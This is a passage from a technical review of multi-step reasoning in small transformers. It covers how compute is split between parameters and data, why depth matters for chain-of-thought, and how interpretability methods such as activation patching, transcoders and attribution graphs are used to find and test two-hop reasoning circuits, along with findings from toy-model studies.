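Wang and colleagues say that their results do not apply directly to models trained on large collections of text. The figure of 124 comes from graphs of at most 10,000 entities, so it would be a poor guide to what a 3B model can do. The dependence on data seems more likely to hold for models trained on text. If the size a model needs grows with the complexity of what it has to reason about, no single parameter count can separate models that reason from models that do not.

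### Spending a fixed budget on parameters or data

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared knowledge and reasoning in models trained on more ordinary data. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and amount of training text. Training a model with $p$ parameters on $t$ tokens takes about $6pt$ operations, so $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations could train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one of 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

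The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters under nine compute budgets. They measured knowledge with questions about facts and used programming tasks as a stand-in for reasoning. For a given budget, the best model for knowledge had more parameters than the best model for text in general, while the best model for programming had fewer parameters and was trained on more data.

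Roberts and colleagues' standard training mix was about 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code, which might have explained why knowledge favoured larger models than code did. To test this, they varied the shares under the smallest compute budget. More relevant text raised the best parameter count for both skills, but knowledge still favoured larger models when the two had equal shares. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

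This agrees with the small effect of additional rules in Wang's experiments, but code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Writing a program can depend on remembering how a library works, and predicting the next line of a familiar function may take no multi-step reasoning. The study also measures how best to divide a limited amount of computation between model size and training data, rather than the smallest model that can do a task. A developer with more computation may train a small model on much more data than the best division of a smaller amount would suggest.

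### Depth still matters when a model writes its steps

Chain-of-thought theory implies that a model of fixed depth can handle longer problems by writing more, but this holds only if the model can work out what to write next. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in the *Physics of Language Models* series, found that shallow models struggled to do this.

Researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The sentences came in random order, and some described quantities that didn't affect the answer. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrapped around to 0 after 22. The training solutions included every necessary step and no others.

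A model with about 100 million parameters solved 99% of new problems like those in training. Its training solutions had at most 21 operations, but it still solved about 80% of the hardest problems, which took up to 32. The researchers kept the solution patterns in the test separate from those in training, so the model could not have memorised them.

Depth mattered more than size. A model with 16 layers of width 576 solved longer problems than one with 4 layers of width 1,920, although the shallower model was twice as large. Both models could write out their steps.

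Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to planning that a model does internally before it writes. Suppose a problem defines $X = 3+2$, $E = 3+X$ and $Y = X+2$, and the task is to find $Y$. To write the shortest solution, a model has to work out before it starts that $Y$ depends on $X$ but not on $E$. In a long problem, it must trace the dependencies back through many sentences. The researchers could read from the models' hidden states which quantities a solution would need, before the models had written any of it. A chain of thought does not help with this planning unless the model also writes down the plan.

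Gemma 2 2B already has 26 layers, so the comparison does not show that released small models are too shallow. A model could also rely less on depth by writing out its planning, or by computing every quantity, needed or not. The solutions in this experiment allowed neither, so depth may have mattered more than it would for a model trained to reason at length.

### Written steps in models with a million parameters

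Early experiments on chain-of-thought prompting suggested that writing out steps helps only at around 100 billion parameters. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) found a benefit in models about 100,000 times smaller. Models of that size cannot write coherent English, so the researchers trained them on strings of nested brackets.

One task was to find the most deeply nested pair and list the opening brackets that lead to it. In the string `([]{()})`, the deepest pair is the inner `()`, so the answer is `({(`. Another was to find the largest group of adjacent empty pairs with nothing else inside the same enclosing brackets. Some models trained on the strings and answers alone, while others also trained on a trace, a series of steps that removed irrelevant brackets until only the answer was left. In the example above, the trace would remove `[]`, leaving `({()})`.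 Valle and Reid call this protoreasoning.

The models had enough capacity for the tasks even without traces. When Valle and Reid trained them on strings of a single depth, the models found the deepest pair in 99.8% of new strings of that depth, but scored 0% at other depths. They had difficulty learning a method that worked on unfamiliar structures.

Valle and Reid left some nesting depths, or group sizes in the other task, out of training and tested the models on those. Training on a range of structures helped, and traces usually helped further. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

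| Part left out of training | Deepest pair, no trace | Deepest pair, trace | Largest group, no trace | Largest group, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Replacing the content of the traces with dots during training reduced accuracy on the deepest pair from 98.0% to 4.3% for strings from the middle of the range. Training with no trace at all gave far better results.

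These models learned from thousands of correct traces on a narrow task, whereas the models in the 2022 experiments had only a few examples in a prompt. The result therefore shows that a model of almost any size can benefit from written steps if the task is simple enough and its training includes such steps, but not that a tiny model could reason about ordinary questions.

Traces did worst when training left out the shallowest strings. Each string had 32 pairs of brackets, and the full trace removes one pair at a time. A string 25 pairs deep needs about 7 removals, but one only 5 pairs deep needs about 27. Models trained on deep strings therefore had to write much longer traces than any in their training data, and they often failed. Ye and colleagues' models were much better at producing solutions longer than those in training, but they were about 100 times larger and had a different task,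 so it is unclear whether size made the difference.

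## How a reasoning circuit is found and tested

Storage requirements, which Johnston and colleagues used, give only indirect evidence of how a model reaches an answer. For direct evidence, researchers have to look inside the model and change what they find there. The Dallas question illustrates how they do this.

### Choosing the prompts

A circuit can only explain something the model does, so researchers start with a question that the model answers reliably. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", for which the answer is "Sacramento". In the experiments below, the Dallas prompt is the clean prompt and the Oakland prompt is the corrupted one.

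The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other, and they should differ only in the fact under study. Comparing them can't isolate how a model handles what they have in common. This pair can show how a model represents the state, but not how it represents the request for a capital, which both prompts share. To study that, a researcher could pair the Dallas prompt with one that asks for the state's governor.

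Researchers also need a single number to track. A common choice is the score the model gives to "Austin" minus the score it gives to "Sacramento". A positive difference means the model favours Austin over Sacramento, and a change that raises both scores equally leaves the difference the same.

Before looking inside the model, researchers check that it can recall both facts separately and try to exclude shortcuts. Shortcuts are hard to exclude with the Dallas question because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so Yang and colleagues' filter would have discarded it. The question is popular because its steps are easy to recognise, but a study that needs to exclude shortcuts should add questions that pass such a filter.

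### Reading the hidden states

A quick way to look for Texas is the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for each token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$p_i^{l} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_i^{l})\right).$$

Here $\text{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If "Texas" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "Austin" only later, the model may have computed the state before the city. The method needs only one forward pass. It often fails in early layers, where hidden states may not yet have the format that $W_U$ requires, and it can detect only ideas that a single token can express.

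Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode its hidden states. A researcher copies the hidden state at "Dallas" into a different prompt, such as one that leads the model to repeat or describe the content of a marked position, and reads what the model writes. This can work where the logit lens fails, and the answer can be several words long. But if the model writes "Texas", it may have inferred this while processing the second prompt, from a hidden state that contained only "Dallas".

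Neither method shows that the model uses the decoded information. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that respond to a subject the same way whatever the question, so "Texas" might also appear when the prompt asks for the population of Dallas. Running the same decoder on such a prompt is a useful control.

### Patching activations

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on the Dallas prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Oakland prompt and replaces one hidden state with its saved counterpart. If that state carries the information that matters, the model should move from Sacramento towards Austin. The usual measure is

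$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austin's score minus Sacramento's is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If a patch raises the difference on the corrupted prompt to 2.5, the recovery is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$, so the patch reverses three quarters of the drop caused by the corruption.

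In this pair of prompts, only the city name and the final "is" are worth patching. Attention heads can use earlier positions but not later ones, so the hidden states before the city name are identical in both runs. Patching each of the two positions separately at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers takes 52 runs.

Patching an early layer at the city's position should restore the answer "Austin" almost completely, because nearly everything the model later computes about the city depends on that activation. Patching a late layer there should do little, because attention heads have already copied the relevant information to the final position. At "is", the pattern should reverse. The layers where recovery shifts from one position to the other indicate when the information moved.

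Such a sweep locates information about the city, but a whole hidden state could contain Dallas, Texas and Austin at once. To narrow this down, researchers can patch the hidden state from the city's position into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. If the hidden state mainly promotes Austin, the model should output Austin. If it identifies the place, the model should output Houston. Even if the model outputs Houston, the hidden state might contain only Dallas, which later layers then map to Texas. Distinguishing these two cases requires smaller units than whole hidden states.

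Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting states from the Oakland run into the Dallas run to see which ones stop the model from answering Austin. The two directions can give different results. If two components each carry enough information about Texas, restoring either one may bring back Austin, while corrupting only one may leave the answer unchanged.

### Tracing the connections

A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, called edges. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports around 10,000 possible edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and around a million in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching each edge separately in the larger model would take around a million runs per prompt.

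Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how much the final score would change if a component's input changed slightly. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$s(u \rightarrow v) \approx \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the difference between the scores for Austin and Sacramento. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

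The estimate assumes that the effect follows a straight line, and it can be badly wrong when the effect doesn't. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 2 points to Austin's score, but raising it further adds nothing. At 3, the gradient is zero, so the method estimates no effect, although the true effect is 2 points. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. At activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 2, 0 and 0. Their average is two thirds, and multiplying it by the full change of 3 gives the true effect of 2 points.

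Researchers then usually average each edge's score over many prompts, rank the edges, and keep the smallest set that preserves enough of the model's behaviour. As Rai and colleagues describe the common practice, the target is generally at least 80% on prompts that played no part in the search. The measure is faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

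$G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. The formula has the same form as recovery. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. A score above 1 is possible if the disabled components were working against the right answer.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also calculate completeness by applying the same formula with the circuit disabled and the rest of the model intact. Completeness should be close to 0. If it were 0.5, half of the preference for Austin would remain without the circuit, so the model must have another way to reach the answer.

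Both scores depend on how components are disabled. A researcher can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on the Oakland prompt. The activation may rarely be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the question. Components set to their Oakland values still carry the request for a capital, so a circuit can score well without including the components that handle that request. Averaging over varied prompts removes most of the request too, which makes the test harder to pass.

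### Transcoders

Attention heads and whole MLPs are often too coarse to separate Texas from Dallas, because one MLP can respond to thousands of ideas. Single neurons are smaller, but many also respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through MLPs.

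If $h$ is the input to an MLP, the transcoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{m}$ is close to the MLP's real output, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. According to Hanna and colleagues, such a dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. With this many features, one can respond mainly to Texas and another to state capitals. Researchers label the features by reading the passages that activate them most strongly.

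In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the same feature doesn't have to be repeated in every layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path through the resulting graph was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover a single layer.

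The simplification can hide interactions between features. In the single-layer graph, a path ran through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, and Denmark features reinforced them. The cross-layer graph merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer and lost this interaction. If the original model works as the single-layer graph suggests, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. For two-hop questions, a feature's layer in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence of when the model completes a hop.

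### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model that is easier to study than the original but less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

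To study one prompt, researchers make two corrections. First, they add error terms, the differences between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoders' reconstructions. Second, they freeze the attention patterns (the weight each head gives to every position) and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that both models compute the answer in the same way.

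Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from features for capitals, 0.5 directly from Dallas features and 1 from error terms, for a total of 6.5. The attribution graph is made up of these edges, the edges from the prompt's tokens and the edges to the possible answers. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there, and the graph doesn't explain what produced that part of the input.

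Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank each feature by its influence on the output through all paths, direct and indirect. If the matrix $A$ holds the absolute strengths of the edges, scaled so that each feature's inputs add up to 1, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The term $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, $A^3$ covers paths of three, and so on. Pruning removes the parts of the graph with the least influence. For one prompt about an acronym, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

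| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The last column counts pruned features as unexplained, along with the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues also call this measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit described above. A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but it leaves out 42% of the important inputs. Researchers usually simplify further by grouping similar features by hand, for instance putting every Texas feature in one box, so how a diagram looks depends partly on their judgement.

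Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information a head copied from "Dallas" to the final position, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has extended the method to cover this. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the team's graphs add features for attention and list which pairs of features led a head to attend from one position to another. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, by Lin, Chanin and Hanna, announced public access to such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with the Dallas question as the example.

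### Checking a graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. If the graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, suppressing the Texas features in the original model should lower Austin's score and leave the features for capitals mostly unchanged.

Replacing Texas with California tests a more specific prediction, that the model will answer Sacramento. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, within layers 16 to 21. Gemma 2 2B then favoured Sacramento. Changes this large can push a model into states it would never normally reach, so it helps to repeat the experiment with unrelated features at the same strength. If those also produced Sacramento, the original result would be weak evidence for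 the role of the California features.

Either a lookup or a sum of separate cues could explain a successful swap, since Sacramento could also become the top answer if the California features promoted everything Californian. To tell the two apart, a researcher could make the same swap in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city and check whether the California features raise the score of Los Angeles or still raise Sacramento's. If the features have much the same effect whatever the question, the model is probably adding up cues.

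Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more generally by disabling features in the original model and comparing the effects on other features with those the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted the effects well but far from exactly. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. A multi-step path depends on several such effects in a row, so researchers need to check its later steps directly.

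### An open library for small models

The circuit-tracer library lets other researchers apply this method to openly released models. Hanna and colleagues developed it for models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools had handled only up to 2 billion. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and one prompt. The library traces the effects behind the most likely next tokens, using the top ten or as many as make up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. It then prunes the graph and displays it in a browser, where the user can group and label features. The user can also change the features' activations and see how the output changes.

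Gemma 2 2B runs on a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Google offers free online access to a 15 GB card. People who do not write code can get graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B on the Neuronpedia website.

A model needs a transcoder for each of its MLPs before the library can trace it. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a later version uploaded from a developer's own copy of the library, lists these public sets:

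| Model family | Sizes | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Single-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Single-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

The list covers small models well but has no transcoders for Qwen2.5, the family VibeThinker-3B came from. Training new ones takes a lot of computing power. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The stored activations took up about 4 TB after compression, instead of about 20 TB.

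Transcoders may not always be necessary. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using a more accurate way of calculating gradients. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they ignored neurons with weak activations. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would apply the same tracing method to both. Subject-verb agreement takes little multi-step reasoning, but they also traced the Dallas question with their method.

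### Five tests for a clear circuit

Researchers have no agreed standard for when they have found a reasoning circuit. The five tests below combine criteria from published studies, none of which proposes the whole list.

| Test | What it means for the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| The intermediate result is readable | Texas appears in the hidden states before the model settles on Austin |
| Swapping it changes the answer as predicted | Replacing Texas with California gives Sacramento |
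| The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | The model still prefers Austin when everything outside the circuit is disabled |
| It holds across many prompts | The same components work for other cities, states and wordings |
| It works on combinations not seen in training | The model finds the right capital for a city whose link to that capital never appeared in its training data |

Few studies attempt all five. Studies that use attribution graphs usually cover readability and swapping, on one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to test whether their simplified diagrams alone can reproduce a model's behaviour, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. Studies that use edge attribution patching usually test whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour on new prompts, but the resulting edges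 may contain nothing recognisable as an intermediate result.

Testing unseen combinations is especially hard in released models because researchers can rarely search their training data. A model that fails this test may still have a multi-step circuit that works only for facts that appeared at the right hop in training, as in Johnston and colleagues' models.

The tests also need thresholds. A circuit with 80% faithfulness meets the usual target, but the remaining 20% could include a shortcut. A circuit that works for 45 of 50 states might count as general for some purposes but not others.

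### How the evidence can mislead

A hidden state can contain Texas without the model using that information, so being able to read it there can make the state look more important than it is. Backup components can hide a head's importance. If a researcher disables the head that normally carries Texas to the final position, another head may take over, and the model will still output Austin. Disabling both heads would reveal their role, but testing every pair in a large model takes too many runs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against ignoring a mechanism merely because the model can produce the answer without it, particularly when several mechanisms contribute in parallel.

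Averaging over prompts can combine several mechanisms into what looks like one circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B with two unrelated tasks, simple addition and remembering which object was in which box. They found one circuit for each task and a third for an equal mixture of both, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks.

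| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scored at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Its scores alone do not establish that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

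The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as by changing the sentence structure or the number of people involved, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

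They propose grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two variants, but the resulting circuits split clearly by variant in only four. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

Questions about state capitals could easily mix mechanisms in this way. A model might have memorised the answer for Dallas but need two lookups for a small town, and averaging over both would hide the difference. Attribution graphs avoid this because each covers a single prompt, but Hanna and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of a task.

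A failed search does not show that there is no circuit. The relevant features may be missing from the transcoders and end up in the error terms, the important step may lie in the frozen attention patterns, or the decoder may not detect the form in which a model stores Texas. Lindsey and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain how the model handled most of the prompts they tried, although it must have computed its answers somehow.

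A negative result can come from measuring in the wrong place. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons were about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Earlier comparisons had used the output, and many researchers believed that these circuits had to be very large. A failure to find a two-hop circuit in a 3B model would therefore mean more if the same method could detect a circuit in that model that had already been confirmed by other means.

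## Circuits in small transformers trained on reasoning puzzles

The clearest multi-step circuits that researchers have found are in small models that do nothing but solve one kind of puzzle.

### Finding a path by working backwards

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a model that finds paths in trees. Each tree consists of nodes, with links from parents to children. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the links, then names a goal (a node without children) and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal.

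Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, D→E and E→G, and the goal is G. The model must first choose between B and C, but A's links alone don't show which one leads to G. Working upwards from G is easier, because each node has only one parent. G's parent is E, E's is D, D's is B, and B's is A, so the first step from A is to B. The model writes only the downward path, so it has to do the upward search internally before it writes B.

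The model has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers' formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ such trees, too many for the model to have memorised.

In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent's name to its child's position, so that G's position now holds the link E→G. The same head copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, the head finds the link whose child is the node that the previous layer added at the last position, and adds that link's parent:

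| Layer | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G, the goal |
| 2 | E |
| 3 | D |
| 4 | B |
| 5 | A, the root |

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. With six layers, the model can climb at most five levels in this way.

They tested the first step by checking whether a probe could read a complete link from the child's position. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. They tested the climbing with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there, however else the trees differ. They swapped these outputs and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale like that of faithfulness, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means the intact model.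 For paths of up to five levels, the swaps preserved nearly 100% of the performance. This is stronger evidence about what a state represents than ordinary activation patching, which can show that the state matters to the answer.

### Working memory in spare positions

When a path in these trees is longer than five levels, the model also uses positions in the prompt that it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. At each of these positions it chains backwards from some node, in parallel with the search from the goal. The links come before the goal in the prompt, so the model builds these partial paths without access to the goal. If the last position holds the path B→C→G and a spare position holds A→E→B, a later head can join them at B and climb two levels at once.

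A probe could read the partial paths at these positions after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the hidden states there with states from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four levels and very little for paths of five, but for longer paths it clearly weakened the model's preference for the right node. The model therefore relies on the spare positions only when backward chaining from the goal is not enough.

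The model also has a fallback for long paths. In the last two layers, the heads lower a node's score for each link in which it is the child and raise it for each link in which it is the parent. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes, but nodes without children only have their scores lowered. The heads ignore links that start at the current node, so they don't lower its children's scores, and they raise the scores of any that have children of their own. This one-step lookahead is a sensible guess, because a node without children can be on the path only if it is the goal.

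Once the researchers allowed for the lookahead in their causal scrubbing, they recovered most of the model's performance at all path lengths. Few circuits have such complete support, although the analysis covered only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree up. The model combined a multi-step algorithm with a heuristic to reach near-perfect accuracy, and the researchers could not have identified either from the test score alone.

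A model needs less depth if it can write out the upward search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) considers a single-layer transformer on the same task. Such a model would write the path from the goal up to the root, identify the root as the turning point, and then write the path in reverse.

### A circuit that forms long after memorisation

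In the tree puzzle, the prompt contains every fact the model needs. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* covers the harder case, in which the model has to recall facts from its weights. The Ohio State University researchers trained 8-layer transformers with roughly 57 million parameters in their layers. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle", and trained the models on all 40,000 facts. They also trained them on two-hop examples built from 95% of the facts, which I will call practised facts.

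 The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop example.

With 7.2 two-hop examples for each practised fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%, even when both facts were practised. With further training, accuracy on new questions combining two practised facts rose to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps. Such a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking.

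Each question has three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. In the fully trained model, the lower layers look up the bridge and store it at the first relation's position by layer 5. The upper layers then use the bridge and the second relation to look up the answer. The researchers traced this circuit with activation patching, counting how often a patch changed the model's top answer.

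Before grokking, the logit lens could already detect the bridge at layer 5, but replacing the hidden state there rarely changed the answer. The model had apparently memorised the answers to its training questions instead of using the bridge. During grokking, the bridge's influence on the answer grew substantially.

The researchers' explanation for the change is that looking up two facts takes less storage than memorising answers. With $F$ practised facts and $\phi$ two-hop examples per fact, the amounts to store are

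$$N_{\text{memorise}} = F + \phi F, \qquad N_{\text{look up}} \le 2F.$$

The limit of $2F$ allows for one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, as in Johnston and colleagues' account. For 38,000 practised facts and a ratio of 7.2, memorising requires storing 311,600 items, while looking up requires at most 76,000. Training included weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero and so favours the solution that stores fewer items. Stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner, as this explanation predicts.

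A higher ratio of examples to facts also helped. At 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no such difference. Based on the storage count, looking up should be favored at any ratio above 1, but *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* puts the threshold for grokking in these experiments at about 5.4. The effect of a small saving in storage may be too small or too slow.

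Larger models needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same way. In particular, longer training did not help when both facts were isolated. After 2 million steps, the model still could not answer these questions, although it had learned every fact involved.

The model did succeed with isolated facts when it had to compare two entities, such as by age. It learned, again through grokking, to look up both ages at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Greenblatt's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar advantage for facts that a model can recall in parallel.

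### Why unfamiliar second hops fail

A question about two isolated facts could fail at either hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by a team mainly at Xi'an Jiaotong University, separates the possibilities. The team trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model on the same kind of data and tested all four combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% |
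| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% |

Only the second fact in a two-hop question has to be practised. The model also learned to answer questions whose first fact was isolated, though later in training than questions with two practised facts.

To find out why, the team looked at how the model represents the bridge at layer 5. Many facts can lead to the same bridge. If Michelle is both Barack's wife and someone else's friend, the upper layers can treat the two cases alike only if the lower layers represent her similarly in both. The team took the hidden state for a bridge from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reaches the same bridge through another fact. They also replaced the hidden state at the second relation's position with one from a two-hop question that has a different answer, so that the model could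 not get the right answer from traces already stored there.

Early in training, these swaps usually broke the answer. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to generalise to new questions with two practised facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, at about the time the model began to answer questions that start from an isolated fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring that position. The matching timing supports the team's view that consistent representations make generalisation possible, but timing alone cannot prove it.

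The second hop fails because the upper layers learn from single facts only to convert an answer into an output, after the lower layers have found it. A linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Blocking the last position from reading the entity's position in layers 6 to 8 barely affected accuracy on single facts, whereas blocking its access to the bridge in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

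The upper layers therefore learn to look up a fact only if it appears as a second hop during training. They can evidently do lookups, but training never requires one for an isolated fact. The team tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on isolated facts, with hidden states from layer 5 as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on isolated second hops rose substantially, without any new two-hop examples.

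### Repairing the second hop

The Xi'an team also tried a simpler repair, looping, in which layers 5 to 8 share weights with layers 1 to 4, so the model runs the same four layers, with the same stored facts, twice. The table gives the accuracy of these looped models on invented facts and on real ones from Wikidata.

| Facts | Both practised | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
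|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the team gives lower figures for invented facts, about 80% when only the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are. By either set of figures, the improvement on isolated second facts is very large.

Sharing weights also changed the model's representations. In the looped model, the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 closely resembled the state the same entity produces at layer 1 when it appears in the prompt (cosine similarity 0.81). In the ordinary model, the similarity was about zero. The looped model's second pass can therefore treat a bridge much like an entity named in the question.

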